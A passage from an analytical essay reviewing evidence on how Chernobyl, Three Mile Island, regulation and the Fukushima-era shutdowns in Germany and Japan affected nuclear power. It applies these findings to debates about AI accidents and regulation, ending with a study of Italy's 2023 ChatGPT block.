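Across all 34 countries, growth fell by 0.30 reactors per country per year. It fell by 0.70 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and did not fall in the other 19. Allowing each country its own long-term trend changes the declines to 1.01 in democracies and 0.30 in the rest. The slowdown then appears in both groups but is still much larger in democracies.

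This agrees with Fuhrmann's finding about democracies, and makes sense if voters and interest groups have more influence in democracies. However, 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985 were in democracies. A country that adds few reactors cannot slow down by much, so part of the contrast may reflect where the reactors were.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that Chernobyl affected every country at once, so there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. The regression attributes to the accident any difference between the two periods that income and the long-term trends don't explain. Anything else that slowed nuclear growth in the late 1980s or the 1990s therefore makes Chernobyl look more important than it was.

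### Orders, construction starts and openings

The two studies seem to contradict each other on the United States. Csereklyei attributes the American decline to Three Mile Island and finds no additional effect of Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues show that the number of American reactors rose steeply through the early 1980s, despite Three Mile Island, and levelled off only after Chernobyl.

Both can be right because reactors take so long to build. Suppose a utility orders a reactor in 1973, builders break ground in 1975, and the plant opens in 1985. The plant adds to the count of operating reactors six years after Three Mile Island, even though the utility ordered it six years before the accident.

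Now suppose, purely for illustration, that every reactor follows this timetable and that utilities place no orders after 1974:

| What researchers count | Last year with any | First year with none |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 1974 | 1975 |
| Construction starts | 1976 | 1977 |
| Openings | 1986 | 1987 |

In this example, neither accident contributed to the end of growth in reactor openings. But someone who counts openings might well blame Chernobyl, because growth stopped just after it.

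Csereklyei notes that construction starts worldwide fell significantly from 1977, two years before Three Mile Island. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs are the usual explanations. None of the three studies counts reactor orders, which probably began to decline even earlier.

Reactor totals also suggest that the industry went on to finish many plants that were already under construction when Chernobyl exploded in 1986. Makarin and colleagues count 363 operating reactors in 1985. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* gives 420 for 1989 and 443 for 2019. If the two sources count in the same way, the total rose by about 14 reactors a year from 1985 to 1989, then by fewer than one a year over the next three decades.

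Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the paper by Makarin and colleagues, states that Chernobyl ended nuclear plant construction in the United States. This is wrong if construction means starting new plants. Csereklyei reports that no new construction began there for about thirty years after Three Mile Island, so new starts had already stopped before Chernobyl in 1986.

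An accident can still affect plants already under construction, because regulators can add requirements, protesters can cause delays, and owners can abandon projects. Another working paper on Chernobyl, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. If that is correct, Chernobyl could have reduced openings almost at once, even among reactors that utilities had ordered in the 1970s. A good test would follow every reactor under construction in April 1986 and compare its delays with those of similar plants a few years earlier. Without such a test, it is hard to separate the effect of Chernobyl from the end of the backlog.

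The disagreement between Fuhrmann and Csereklyei over Three Mile Island is harder to settle. Fuhrmann's sample of 129 countries includes many that never had a reactor, which is where he thought accidents mattered most. Csereklyei measured how much countries built, using a sample made up almost entirely of countries that built reactors. She also controlled for the previous year's construction, which may capture some of a decline that had begun before 1979.

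The studies support a narrower claim than the one Just Security makes. Three Mile Island probably deepened a decline that had already begun in the United States and had little effect on construction elsewhere. Chernobyl probably reduced building in many democracies, though the effect wore off in parts of Asia. This is modest support for the accident version of the AI argument, because the accidents hit an industry that was already in trouble. AI in 2026 is growing fast, and the nuclear record provides little evidence about how an accident affects a fast-growing technology.

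### Fossil-fuel lobbying after Chernobyl

Makarin and colleagues think fear alone doesn't explain the slowdown. They looked for signs that the coal, oil and gas industries, which competed with nuclear power, used Chernobyl against it.

In the United States, one study matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to about 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. It compared each member with their own record over time. Members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more fossil-fuel money, but only after Chernobyl. The change was concentrated in close votes, where between 40 and 60 percent voted yes.

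Donations also rose. Compared with firms in other industries, fossil-fuel companies gave about 40 percent more in the 1986 election cycle and 49 percent more over the following decade. Their giving then returned to normal and jumped again after Fukushima. The 1986 increase is only weakly significant, and it came from more companies donating rather than from larger donations. Oil companies had another reason to seek help from Congress that year. Csereklyei recounts that Saudi Arabia had roughly tripled its oil output in 1985 and prices had collapsed.

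The voting evidence has limits too. Money may be a response to votes, since a coal company would have reason to support a member who turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues classed 37 bills as "high-stakes", but only seven dealt with building, licensing or closing plants, while 15 concerned international nuclear agreements and 13 concerned research budgets. They labelled a bill to set up permanent stores for nuclear waste as anti-nuclear, although the industry needed somewhere to put its waste.

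The newspaper analysis covered the three largest dailies in each state for the six months before and after Chernobyl, using ChatGPT to classify articles about nuclear energy. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy significantly more advertising after the accident, but papers that already relied more on such advertising became more hostile to nuclear power. Twice as much earlier fossil-fuel advertising was associated with roughly a fifth more anti-nuclear articles. Editors may have been trying to please advertisers, or writing for readers in coal and oil regions who had their own reasons to dislike nuclear power.

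The British evidence is the most persuasive of the three. Labour Party rules let trade unions sponsor members of Parliament, so MPs' ties to the miners are on record. The miners had lost a long strike in 1985, and Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on them. After Chernobyl, MPs with a mining sponsor increased their anti-nuclear speeches by 0.128 a month relative to other MPs. This is only about one extra speech every eight months, but the average for all MPs was 0.021 a month.

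Makarin and colleagues checked whether these MPs had just become more worried about safety. The MPs did not talk more about hospitals, health or clean water, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar rise. The extra speeches also began mainly in 1987, ahead of a general election, rather than in the weeks when newspapers covered Chernobyl heavily. This suggests that an interest group used the accident. It doesn't show that the speeches stopped any reactors, because Parliament rarely voted on nuclear matters and a central board made most of the decisions.

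The coal and oil interests resemble Andreessen's bootleggers, except that they were outside the nuclear industry and wanted less nuclear power. If they helped turn fear of Chernobyl into fewer reactors, an AI accident might do less lasting damage to the AI industry, unless AI has opponents with as much money and as clear a motive.

### The estimate of 318 million lost life-years

Countries that built fewer reactors burned more fossil fuel, which pollutes the air and shortens lives. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain.

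They began with satellite measurements of particles in the air from 2001 to 2020. Outside China, the haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent when a nuclear plant opened. They converted this drop into a reduction in fine-particle pollution and then into a gain in life expectancy, which they multiplied by the number of people living nearby. On average, one additional plant saved 816,058 life-years.

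To get the number of missing reactors, they multiplied the fall in yearly growth by the number of countries and the number of years since the accident:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 reactors

389 × 816,058 ≈ 317 million life-years

The small gap between this and the published 318 million is unimportant. A more serious problem is that the calculation multiplies 389 reactors by 816,058 life-years per plant, and a plant often has several reactors. If the missing plants had averaged two reactors each, the total would be about 159 million.

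The method also assumes that reactor numbers would have kept growing at the old rate for 38 years, which would have added more reactors than the world had in 1985. It attributes the entire slowdown to Chernobyl, although construction starts had been falling since 1977. And it counts a plant that would have opened in 2020 as saving as many life-years as one that would have opened in 1987.

Makarin and colleagues warn that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin fifteen years after the accident, and a reactor may have replaced more or less coal in the 1980s than it does now. They use the number to illustrate that the harm to health was probably large. That weaker conclusion is reasonable, since coal smoke kills people and reactors produce very little air pollution.

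The life-years lost still don't show that the reaction to Chernobyl was an overreaction, because they count only a cost of the slowdown. Building fewer reactors also reduces the chance of a meltdown. Makarin and colleagues do not estimate this benefit, because meltdowns are very rare and the damage varies greatly, but they say it could be very important. For the same reason, they decline to judge whether the slowdown made the world better or worse off.

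They did find that the slowdown may have made nuclear power more dangerous in one way. Democracies kept old reactors running instead of replacing them, and after Chernobyl the average age of their reactors rose by nearly four years relative to other countries. Older reactors and older designs have more accidents, so the predicted risk per reactor went up. This prediction is based on age and design, not a count of actual accidents, and it covers incidents smaller than meltdowns. With 389 more reactors, the world would have had safer ones on average, but also about twice as many that could fail.

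## Cost records: how far regulation explains nuclear power's decline

Counting reactors shows when countries stopped building them, but not why. People who blame regulation say that safety rules made reactors too expensive, and the way to test that is to check what reactors cost.

American reactors became expensive to build. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* examined 75 plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the earliest plants cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, including interest, while those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100. Construction makes up roughly 70 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling construction costs makes the electricity about 140 percent more expensive if nothing else changes.

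About three-quarters of the increase in nuclear construction costs came from using more labour, materials and equipment per kilowatt. Interest, longer building times and rising prices accounted for the rest. New rules and bad management can both add to all of these costs, and the dispute is about how much of the increase each explains.

### How a rule raises the cost of a reactor

A safety rule costs least when designers know about it before construction begins, but many American rules in the 1970s came later. A utility could get a construction licence without a complete design but needed a second licence to operate the plant, and the rules could change several times in between. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes how crews had to alter or tear out finished work, which disrupted the work around it.

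Documentation slowed construction too. When workers at Diablo Canyon in California found two components in each other's way, they had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. At an ordinary plant, they would have just moved one. Each of the thousands of changes took days or weeks. Nuclear-grade reinforcing steel is the same material that other builders use, but it comes with much more testing and paperwork. By one estimate, quality control makes up 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel.

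Delay is expensive because the owner borrows most of the money years before the plant earns anything. Suppose a reactor costs $6 billion before interest, and the owner borrows that sum in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. The debt when the plant is finished is

D = (K / T) × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / r

where K is the cost before interest, T the number of years of construction and r the interest rate. At 8 percent, a four-year delay has these effects:

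| Schedule | Interest | Total debt at opening |
|---|---|---|
| Six years of building | $1.3 billion | $7.3 billion |
| Ten years of building | $2.7 billion | $8.7 billion |
| Six years of building, then four years waiting to open | $4.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

A four-year delay adds about $1.4 billion if construction is slow throughout, but $2.6 billion if the plant is finished and cannot open, because the owner has by then borrowed the full amount. Diablo Canyon opened about a decade later than its owner had planned, after a long fight over earthquake safety, according to Benson's *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2019).

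Interest may be the smaller part of the cost of a delay. The Energy Information Administration found that plants that took 1 percent longer to build cost 1.2 percent more, even before interest. If that pattern held, a plant that took ten years instead of six would cost about 85 percent more. The agency warns that the extra time didn't directly cause the extra cost. Longer projects also had more design changes, more new rules and less productive workers.

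American plants must also keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This rule relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that halving a dose halves the risk, however small the dose. Under this model, no dose is small enough to ignore, so regulators can always ask for another improvement if they think it reasonable. Critics say this prevents nuclear power from ever competing on price.

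The Institute for Progress doubts that ALARA explains much, since every country has adopted it, including those that built reactors cheaply. This is a good objection, although American regulators may have applied the principle more strictly than others. One of the clearer cases of fear keeping a strict rule in place involved slightly radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to exempt materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem a year, when the average American receives about 620, but it dropped the plan after strong protests from the public, Congress and the press.

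### How much of the increase came from rules

The strongest evidence against regulation is a 1980 estimate, cited by the Institute for Progress, that new rules between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176 percent. From 1971 to 1978, the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 to 143. The changes regulators required after Three Mile Island added much less, an estimated 10 percent to a new plant's labour costs and 15 percent to its materials costs.

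If regulation did make nuclear power too expensive, it did so mostly before the accident. That timing fits the panic version of the argument better than the accident version. But panic is not the only explanation, because regulators were also finding real safety gaps. For example, reactor designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault. A rule that fixes such a gap may be worth having even if it costs a great deal.

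The Energy Information Administration tried to measure the effect of regulation directly, but no count of rules predicted costs better than the date construction began, so it used the date instead. With other factors held constant, costs before interest rose by about 9 percent a year. The agency presumed that this increase reflected regulation, partly offset by experience. Anything else that changed steadily during those years would look like regulation in this calculation, and the agency conceded that it could not separate the effects of changing rules from those of bad management.

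They did find that utilities that managed their own construction built plants for about 35 percent less than utilities that hired an outside manager, though both groups faced the same federal rules. More capable utilities may have been more likely to manage their own construction, so the arrangement may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a gap that large is hard to explain if federal rules alone determined the cost.

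*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of one standard American plant into 61 items and identifies which grew between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and administration, made up 72 percent of the increase, even though the reactor model had not changed. A 1988 government review attributed the increase to many causes, including new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, repeated work and low morale, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

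Eash-Gates and colleagues analyzed costs in more detail for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attributed about 30 percent of the rise in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspections and checks that interrupted work on site, and about another 30 percent to design changes. They attributed the remaining 40 percent to crews working less productively because of problems that no rule directly caused, such as missing tools and poor morale.

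The Institute for Progress misreports the first of these figures, stating that regulation caused at least 30 percent of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988. The estimate covers a longer period and only the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total. Regulation's share of the increase for a whole plant could be higher or lower. For the containment building, 30 percent is probably too low, because some design changes also served safety and constant inspection may have hurt morale.

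Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel that workers building nuclear plants installed per hour fell by about 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by about 50 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity declined five to six times faster in nuclear construction than in construction generally. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, so the response to Three Mile Island probably made unfinished plants more expensive.

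In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear sites reported losing 11 hours a week to missing tools and materials, 8 to interference from other crews and almost 6 to redoing work. Changing rules are an obvious reason for redoing work, and they could also have disrupted deliveries and schedules. But losing more than a working day each week to missing tools and materials suggests that the sites were also poorly managed.

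### Why nuclear plants lost to coal

Coal plants are a useful comparison because the utilities that built them paid the same interest rates and hired in the same labour market. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, reported that a nuclear plant cost only slightly more to build than a coal plant of the same capacity in the early 1970s. By the end of the decade it cost more than 1.5 times as much, and for plants finished in the 1980s the ratio averaged between 2.0 and 2.5. Because nuclear fuel is cheap, a nuclear plant could cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much to build as a coal plant before its electricity became more expensive.

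The magazine had no sympathy for the nuclear industry, but its comparison is fair in one important way, because the later coal plants included expensive equipment to meet new pollution rules. Something specific to nuclear power must therefore have raised its costs. Possible causes include safety rules and the difficulty of building such a complicated plant.

Benson's comparison of American states suggests that politics made nuclear plants slower and more expensive to build. Among plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, nuclear plants took longer and cost more in states with stronger signs of environmental support, such as public opinion, state policy and interest-group activity. The same was not true of coal plants, which should also have cost more if those states were simply expensive places to build. But Benson had no direct measure of local opposition, and he calls his evidence suggestive.

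### The French and South Korean records

Comparing costs across countries helps show whether reactors become more expensive no matter who builds them. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes a 2016 paper by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, who collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and so incurred no interest. The United States was an outlier, as costs rose more slowly in most of the other countries and fell continuously in South Korea. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that nothing inherent in nuclear technology makes its costs rise.

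In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected that conclusion. They were defending their own earlier studies of American and French costs, which the paper they were answering had challenged. Their main objection was that cost figures that leave out interest mislead investors, because slow construction is one of the chief risks of a nuclear project. They also pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era.

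In *Apples and oranges* (2017), Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip answered that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. Both sides have a point, since costs rose in most countries but unusually fast in the United States. Koomey and colleagues' best objection, that the cost figures leave out interest, does nothing to clear regulation of blame. Leaving out interest hides some of the harm regulation can do, because delay is one of the main ways a rule adds to cost.

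The French figures are also disputed. Lovering and her co-authors relied on a report by France's national auditor, which put the construction cost of the French reactors at €73 billion. Koomey and colleagues say the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and other expenses. Adding that and €23 billion of interest, they reach a total of €106 billion. An overnight cost excludes interest by definition, so only the missing €10 billion is a fair complaint about it. Benson notes that better data later showed that Grubler's own earlier estimates for the newer French reactors were too high.

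France built 58 reactors between 1970 and 2000 for much less than American utilities paid, and on average 2.6 years faster. Its national utility refused to change a design partway through a series, so engineers' good ideas had to wait for the next one. One study that Benson cites found that French and American costs fell by about 10 percent each time the number of plants doubled, provided the same firm built the same design. Across the whole American industry, where designs and builders varied, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity.

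South Korea's record is better still, but less certain. One utility designs, builds and operates all the country's reactors and supplies the cost figures, which no independent auditor has checked. Its work abroad gives those figures some support. The Korean reactors at Barakah, in the United Arab Emirates, cost about 25 percent more than planned, whereas the two American reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, cost more than twice their budget.

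France and South Korea had safety rules, including ALARA, and still built reactors for less than the United States did. Each also had one large customer, repeated designs and a government committed to the programme. Their experience suggests that American regulation did the most harm by changing while plants were under construction, and that the same rules would have cost less in an industry with fewer utilities and designs.

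### Weak demand and early cancellations

Utilities also began to need fewer power plants of any kind. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). In 2016, about 500 would have covered average consumption, even with no other kind of power plant.

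Utilities began to shrink their construction programmes and defer new plants in the year of the forecast, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Higher bills and appeals to save energy had reduced demand, and inflation made it hard for utilities to raise money. Nuclear plants suffered most because they needed so much capital before they produced any electricity.

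Interest rates contributed to the trouble, but mainly in the 1980s. Nominal rates rose steeply after the 1973 oil embargo, but so did inflation, and the Energy Information Administration calculates that the real rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates became very high only after 1981, when many plants begun in the mid-1970s were still unfinished.

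In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus writes that costs soared for plants under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. The claim about costs is well supported, but the claim about construction has the order of events wrong, because utilities placed their last orders of that era in 1978, the year before the accident.

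Utilities also cancelled many plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* counted 97 cancellations since 1972, half of them after the accident. Koomey and colleagues put the share before the accident at 40 percent, which is compatible with Time's figure because utilities went on cancelling plants after Time's count. Together the two figures imply roughly 70 cancellations after the accident, somewhat fewer than the nearly 100 that Csereklyei cites.

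Officials at the time usually found several causes for the decline. In *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), Congress's auditors listed slower growth in demand first, then difficulty raising money, then a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system. *Trends in nuclear power*, a 1982 journal article, disputes that overregulation was to blame and gives falling demand growth and cost overruns as the leading reasons. But if rules caused part of the cost overruns, the two explanations overlap. When Carolina Power & Light abandoned two reactors at its Shearon Harris site in 1981, it faced both costly safety upgrades and weakening demand, according to Power Magazine, and either might have been reason enough.

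Orders fell after 1974 probably mostly because utilities expected lower sales and had little reason to order plants of any kind. When they did build, they preferred coal because of the cost of nuclear plants. Regulation accounted for a large part of that cost, perhaps the largest, but the surviving records are not enough to determine its exact share.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

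The industry's own response to Three Mile Island turned out better. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, writes in the Los Angeles Times (2026) that nuclear companies realized one badly run plant could destroy public confidence in all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from each company to inspect the others' plants. The NRC kept the power to make binding rules and punish violations, while the institute looked for new risks and taught companies how to avoid them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar problem of shared reputation among AI companies.

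Victor credits the institute with making plants safer and more profitable. He sits on its advisory board and gives no figures, but the industry's record is consistent with his claim. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they would have produced running at full power all year. By the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent, which increased the output of each reactor by about half. Nuclear power's share of American electricity peaked at about 23 percent in 1995, sixteen years after the accident.

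Safety seems to have improved as well. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island came after relatively few years of reactor operation. American power reactors have since run for a combined total of more than 4,000 years without another meltdown.

It is hard to tell how much of this the institute achieved. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there are no plants outside it for comparison. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, and owners closed some of their worst plants. From the late 1990s, several states also opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running.

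This is still the best case for the idea that the response to an accident can help an industry. Safer plants that ran more of the time benefited both their owners and the public. They did little for companies that wanted to build new plants, because those companies' main problems were construction costs and weak demand.

### Looser rules since 2024

The United States has tried to make building reactors easier before. To stop rules from changing during construction, Congress and the NRC replaced the two licences with one in the 1990s. A company obtains it by submitting a complete design before it starts building. But any departure from the approved design needed further approval, and the first projects under the new system, at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, needed many changes. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

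The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut licensing fees for advanced reactors and directed the NRC to license nuclear power efficiently as well as safely. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactor applications within eighteen months and to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. He gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. Another order set a goal of ten new large reactors under construction by 2030.

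By the end of 2025, companies had announced many projects, and the NRC had cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to return to service. Nobody in the United States had started building a large conventional reactor since 2013. That is weak evidence about the effect of the new rules, because a utility needs years to choose a site, raise money and apply for a licence. Even if a reactor were begun in 2026 and finished in six years, its final cost would not be known until 2032.

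The US Navy's experience is a reason to keep expectations modest about how far reform could lower nuclear costs. The Navy has built reactors for seventy years with stable designs, experienced shipyards and strict safety standards, and it has often kept costs under control. Yet a 1961 naval study estimated that a nuclear-powered surface ship cost about one and a half times as much as an oil-fired one, and nuclear ships have remained more expensive. Loosening the rules could also delay construction, because a utility that expects a later president to tighten them again halfway through a ten-year project has a good reason to wait.

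## Natural experiments on the cost of shutdowns and restrictions

Sudden shutdowns show the cost of a restriction more clearly than construction records do, because the plants already exist and stop running on a known date for reasons unrelated to the electricity market. Germany and Japan both shut down reactors after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Economists have used similar methods to study restrictions on digital technology, including Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023.

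### Coal in place of German reactors

Four days after the tsunami hit Fukushima, Germany took eight of its seventeen reactors offline. The government had recently extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s, but in May 2011 it went back to an older plan to close every reactor by 2022. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimated the cost of the first ten closures up to 2017.

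Jarvis and colleagues compared Germany with a simulated Germany in which the ten reactors kept running. A simple comparison of Germany before and after the closures would mislead, because coal also became cheaper in those years, wind and solar power grew quickly, and companies opened and closed other power stations. For the simulation, they trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million observations of hourly output from 2015 to 2017 to predict how much electricity each power plant generates, given demand, weather, fuel costs and which other plants are available.

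They then ran the model for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors running at an average of 80 percent of capacity. In the second run, the reactors meet part of the demand, so the other plants produce less. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the phase-out.

Germany lost about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. Because the model covers each plant separately, Jarvis and colleagues could estimate how many people lived near the extra smoke, and they concluded that it killed about 1,100 people a year. This makes their estimate much firmer than the 318 million life-years attributed to Chernobyl. The yearly costs were as follows:

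| Effect of the phase-out | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | 1.8 |
| Higher operating costs | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less accident risk and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Net cost | about 12 |

The method does not produce standard errors, so the uncertainty has to be estimated by changing the assumptions. The model predicts plants' output well over a whole year, explaining 93 percent of the variation in data held back for testing. The estimates of how many deaths the pollution caused, and of what those deaths cost, are less certain. When Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, the cost of the deaths came to $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. They call the two results "remarkably consistent", which overstates the agreement between figures that differ by a factor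 of two, although the second method counts only people within 20 kilometres of a plant. Valuing a life at $3 million instead of $7.9 million reduces the total cost to $6.4 billion. The published version of the paper, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

The strongest objection is that Jarvis and colleagues did not measure the reduction in accident risk, whose value is the smallest number in the table. They took from earlier research a figure of about $3 per megawatt-hour, which also covers the cost of storing waste. Even at ten times that value, the benefit would be only about $2 billion a year.

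They also worked out how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even. At $12 billion a year, it would cost about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The highest estimate for Fukushima is $750 billion, so the closures would have to prevent one such accident with a probability of

250 / 750 ≈ 0.33

One estimate they cite gives the world's reactors a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of those reactors, so if they were of average safety, its chance of such an accident over 21 years was about 1 percent at most. At €3 billion a year, the low end of the published range, the break-even probability falls to a little under 10 percent, which is still about ten times Germany's estimated chance.

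Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) acknowledges that the study may overstate the costs and understate the gains, but finds the gap too wide for this to change the conclusion. This seems right. The German phase-out probably did cost more than its expected benefit, though an extremely risk-averse government could still have chosen it. The natural experiment supplied only the cost, and most of the argument for this conclusion comes from decades of experience with reactor accidents around the world.

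The closures also benefited hard-coal plants, whose yearly operating profits rose by an estimated 64 percent. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, which probably softened their opposition. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans still supported the policy, even though it had raised wholesale electricity prices by about 4 percent.

### Electricity prices and cold weather in Japan

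Japan's reactors had all stopped by May 2012. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, asked whether people died because electricity became too expensive to heat their homes properly. Most Japanese heating runs on electricity, and at the time each of ten regions had a single power company whose prices needed government approval. The regions had relied on nuclear power to very different degrees, so their prices rose by different amounts:

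| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Neidell and colleagues used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. They compared each city with itself over time and with cities where prices moved differently. When prices rose by 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less electricity two months later, after they had seen the higher price on a bill. They responded more in winter than in summer, perhaps because people can put on a jumper to keep warm but have few substitutes for air conditioning.

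They then estimated how temperature affects deaths. Compared with a mild day, one extra day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7 percent, and the increase was larger when electricity was expensive. From this they calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, about 19 percent of all deaths from freezing weather. Extending the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths.

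The national figure is less reliable than the one for the cities because it is based on the assumption that the rest of Japan has the same weather and reacts to prices in the same way. The effect of prices on deaths was statistically significant only below 0°C, and hours that cold are common only in the north. Sapporo, the only Hokkaido city in the sample, had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while the average across the cities was 173. However, the result held in tests that excluded the northern regions.

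A more serious objection is that oil prices also affect electricity prices in Japan, and oil peaked above $100 a barrel in 2012. Okinawa had no reactors to close, but its electricity prices still rose by 14 percent. If prices elsewhere would have risen that much anyway, the shutdown explains only about 63 percent of the rise in Tokyo and about half of the rise in Kansai, and the number of deaths it caused would be proportionally lower. Neidell and colleagues control for price movements shared by all the cities when they estimate how people respond to prices, but they attribute the whole increase to the shutdown when they calculate deaths.

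But their study leaves out other harms. Fossil fuels' share of Japan's power generation rose from 62 to 88 percent, and the figure of 1,280 deaths excludes any caused by the extra air pollution. The government put the cost of replacing nuclear power at 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65 percent of national income.

An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), suggests in its abstract that the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident. The published abstract omits this claim, but the article still makes the comparison, giving a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation. Their total of 1,362 is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim holds only for the less certain national figure.

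The comparison is also wrong for judging the shutdown, because closing reactors in 2012 could not save anyone from an accident in 2011. Judging it requires an estimate of how many people would have died in later accidents if Japan had kept its reactors running, which Neidell and colleagues do not provide. The reactors stood in a country with severe earthquakes, and the accident had just exposed a weakness that nobody had fixed, so the risk was probably higher than in Germany. It may still have been too low to justify closing every plant for years. Inspecting the plants and reopening the safest ones early would have avoided some of the deaths from cold at little extra risk.

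### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Although the authority did not act out of fear of catastrophe, the episode is a rare chance to see what happens when a government suddenly cuts off access to a popular AI tool.

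Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured how Italian users' activity changed from the four working days before the block to the four after it, and compared this with the change in Austria, France and Spain. Comparing changes accounts for differences that already existed between the countries. For example, *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers the same block over sixteen weeks, reports 5.33 code submissions a week per developer in Italy and 4.73 in France and Portugal.

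Overall, the block had no statistically significant effect on output. About 23 percent of users produced something on a given day, and the block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. This estimate is compatible with anything from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise in that share. Less experienced users became about 8 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests attached to a project).

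Kreitmeir and Raschky think beginners did better without ChatGPT because the early 2023 version gave them code with errors they could not recognize. They cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. But they concede that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction. Their measure of experience is crude, since it counts anyone who opened an account before 2017 as experienced. The gain in beginners' output is only weakly significant on their main measure, though the evidence for a gain in quality is stronger.

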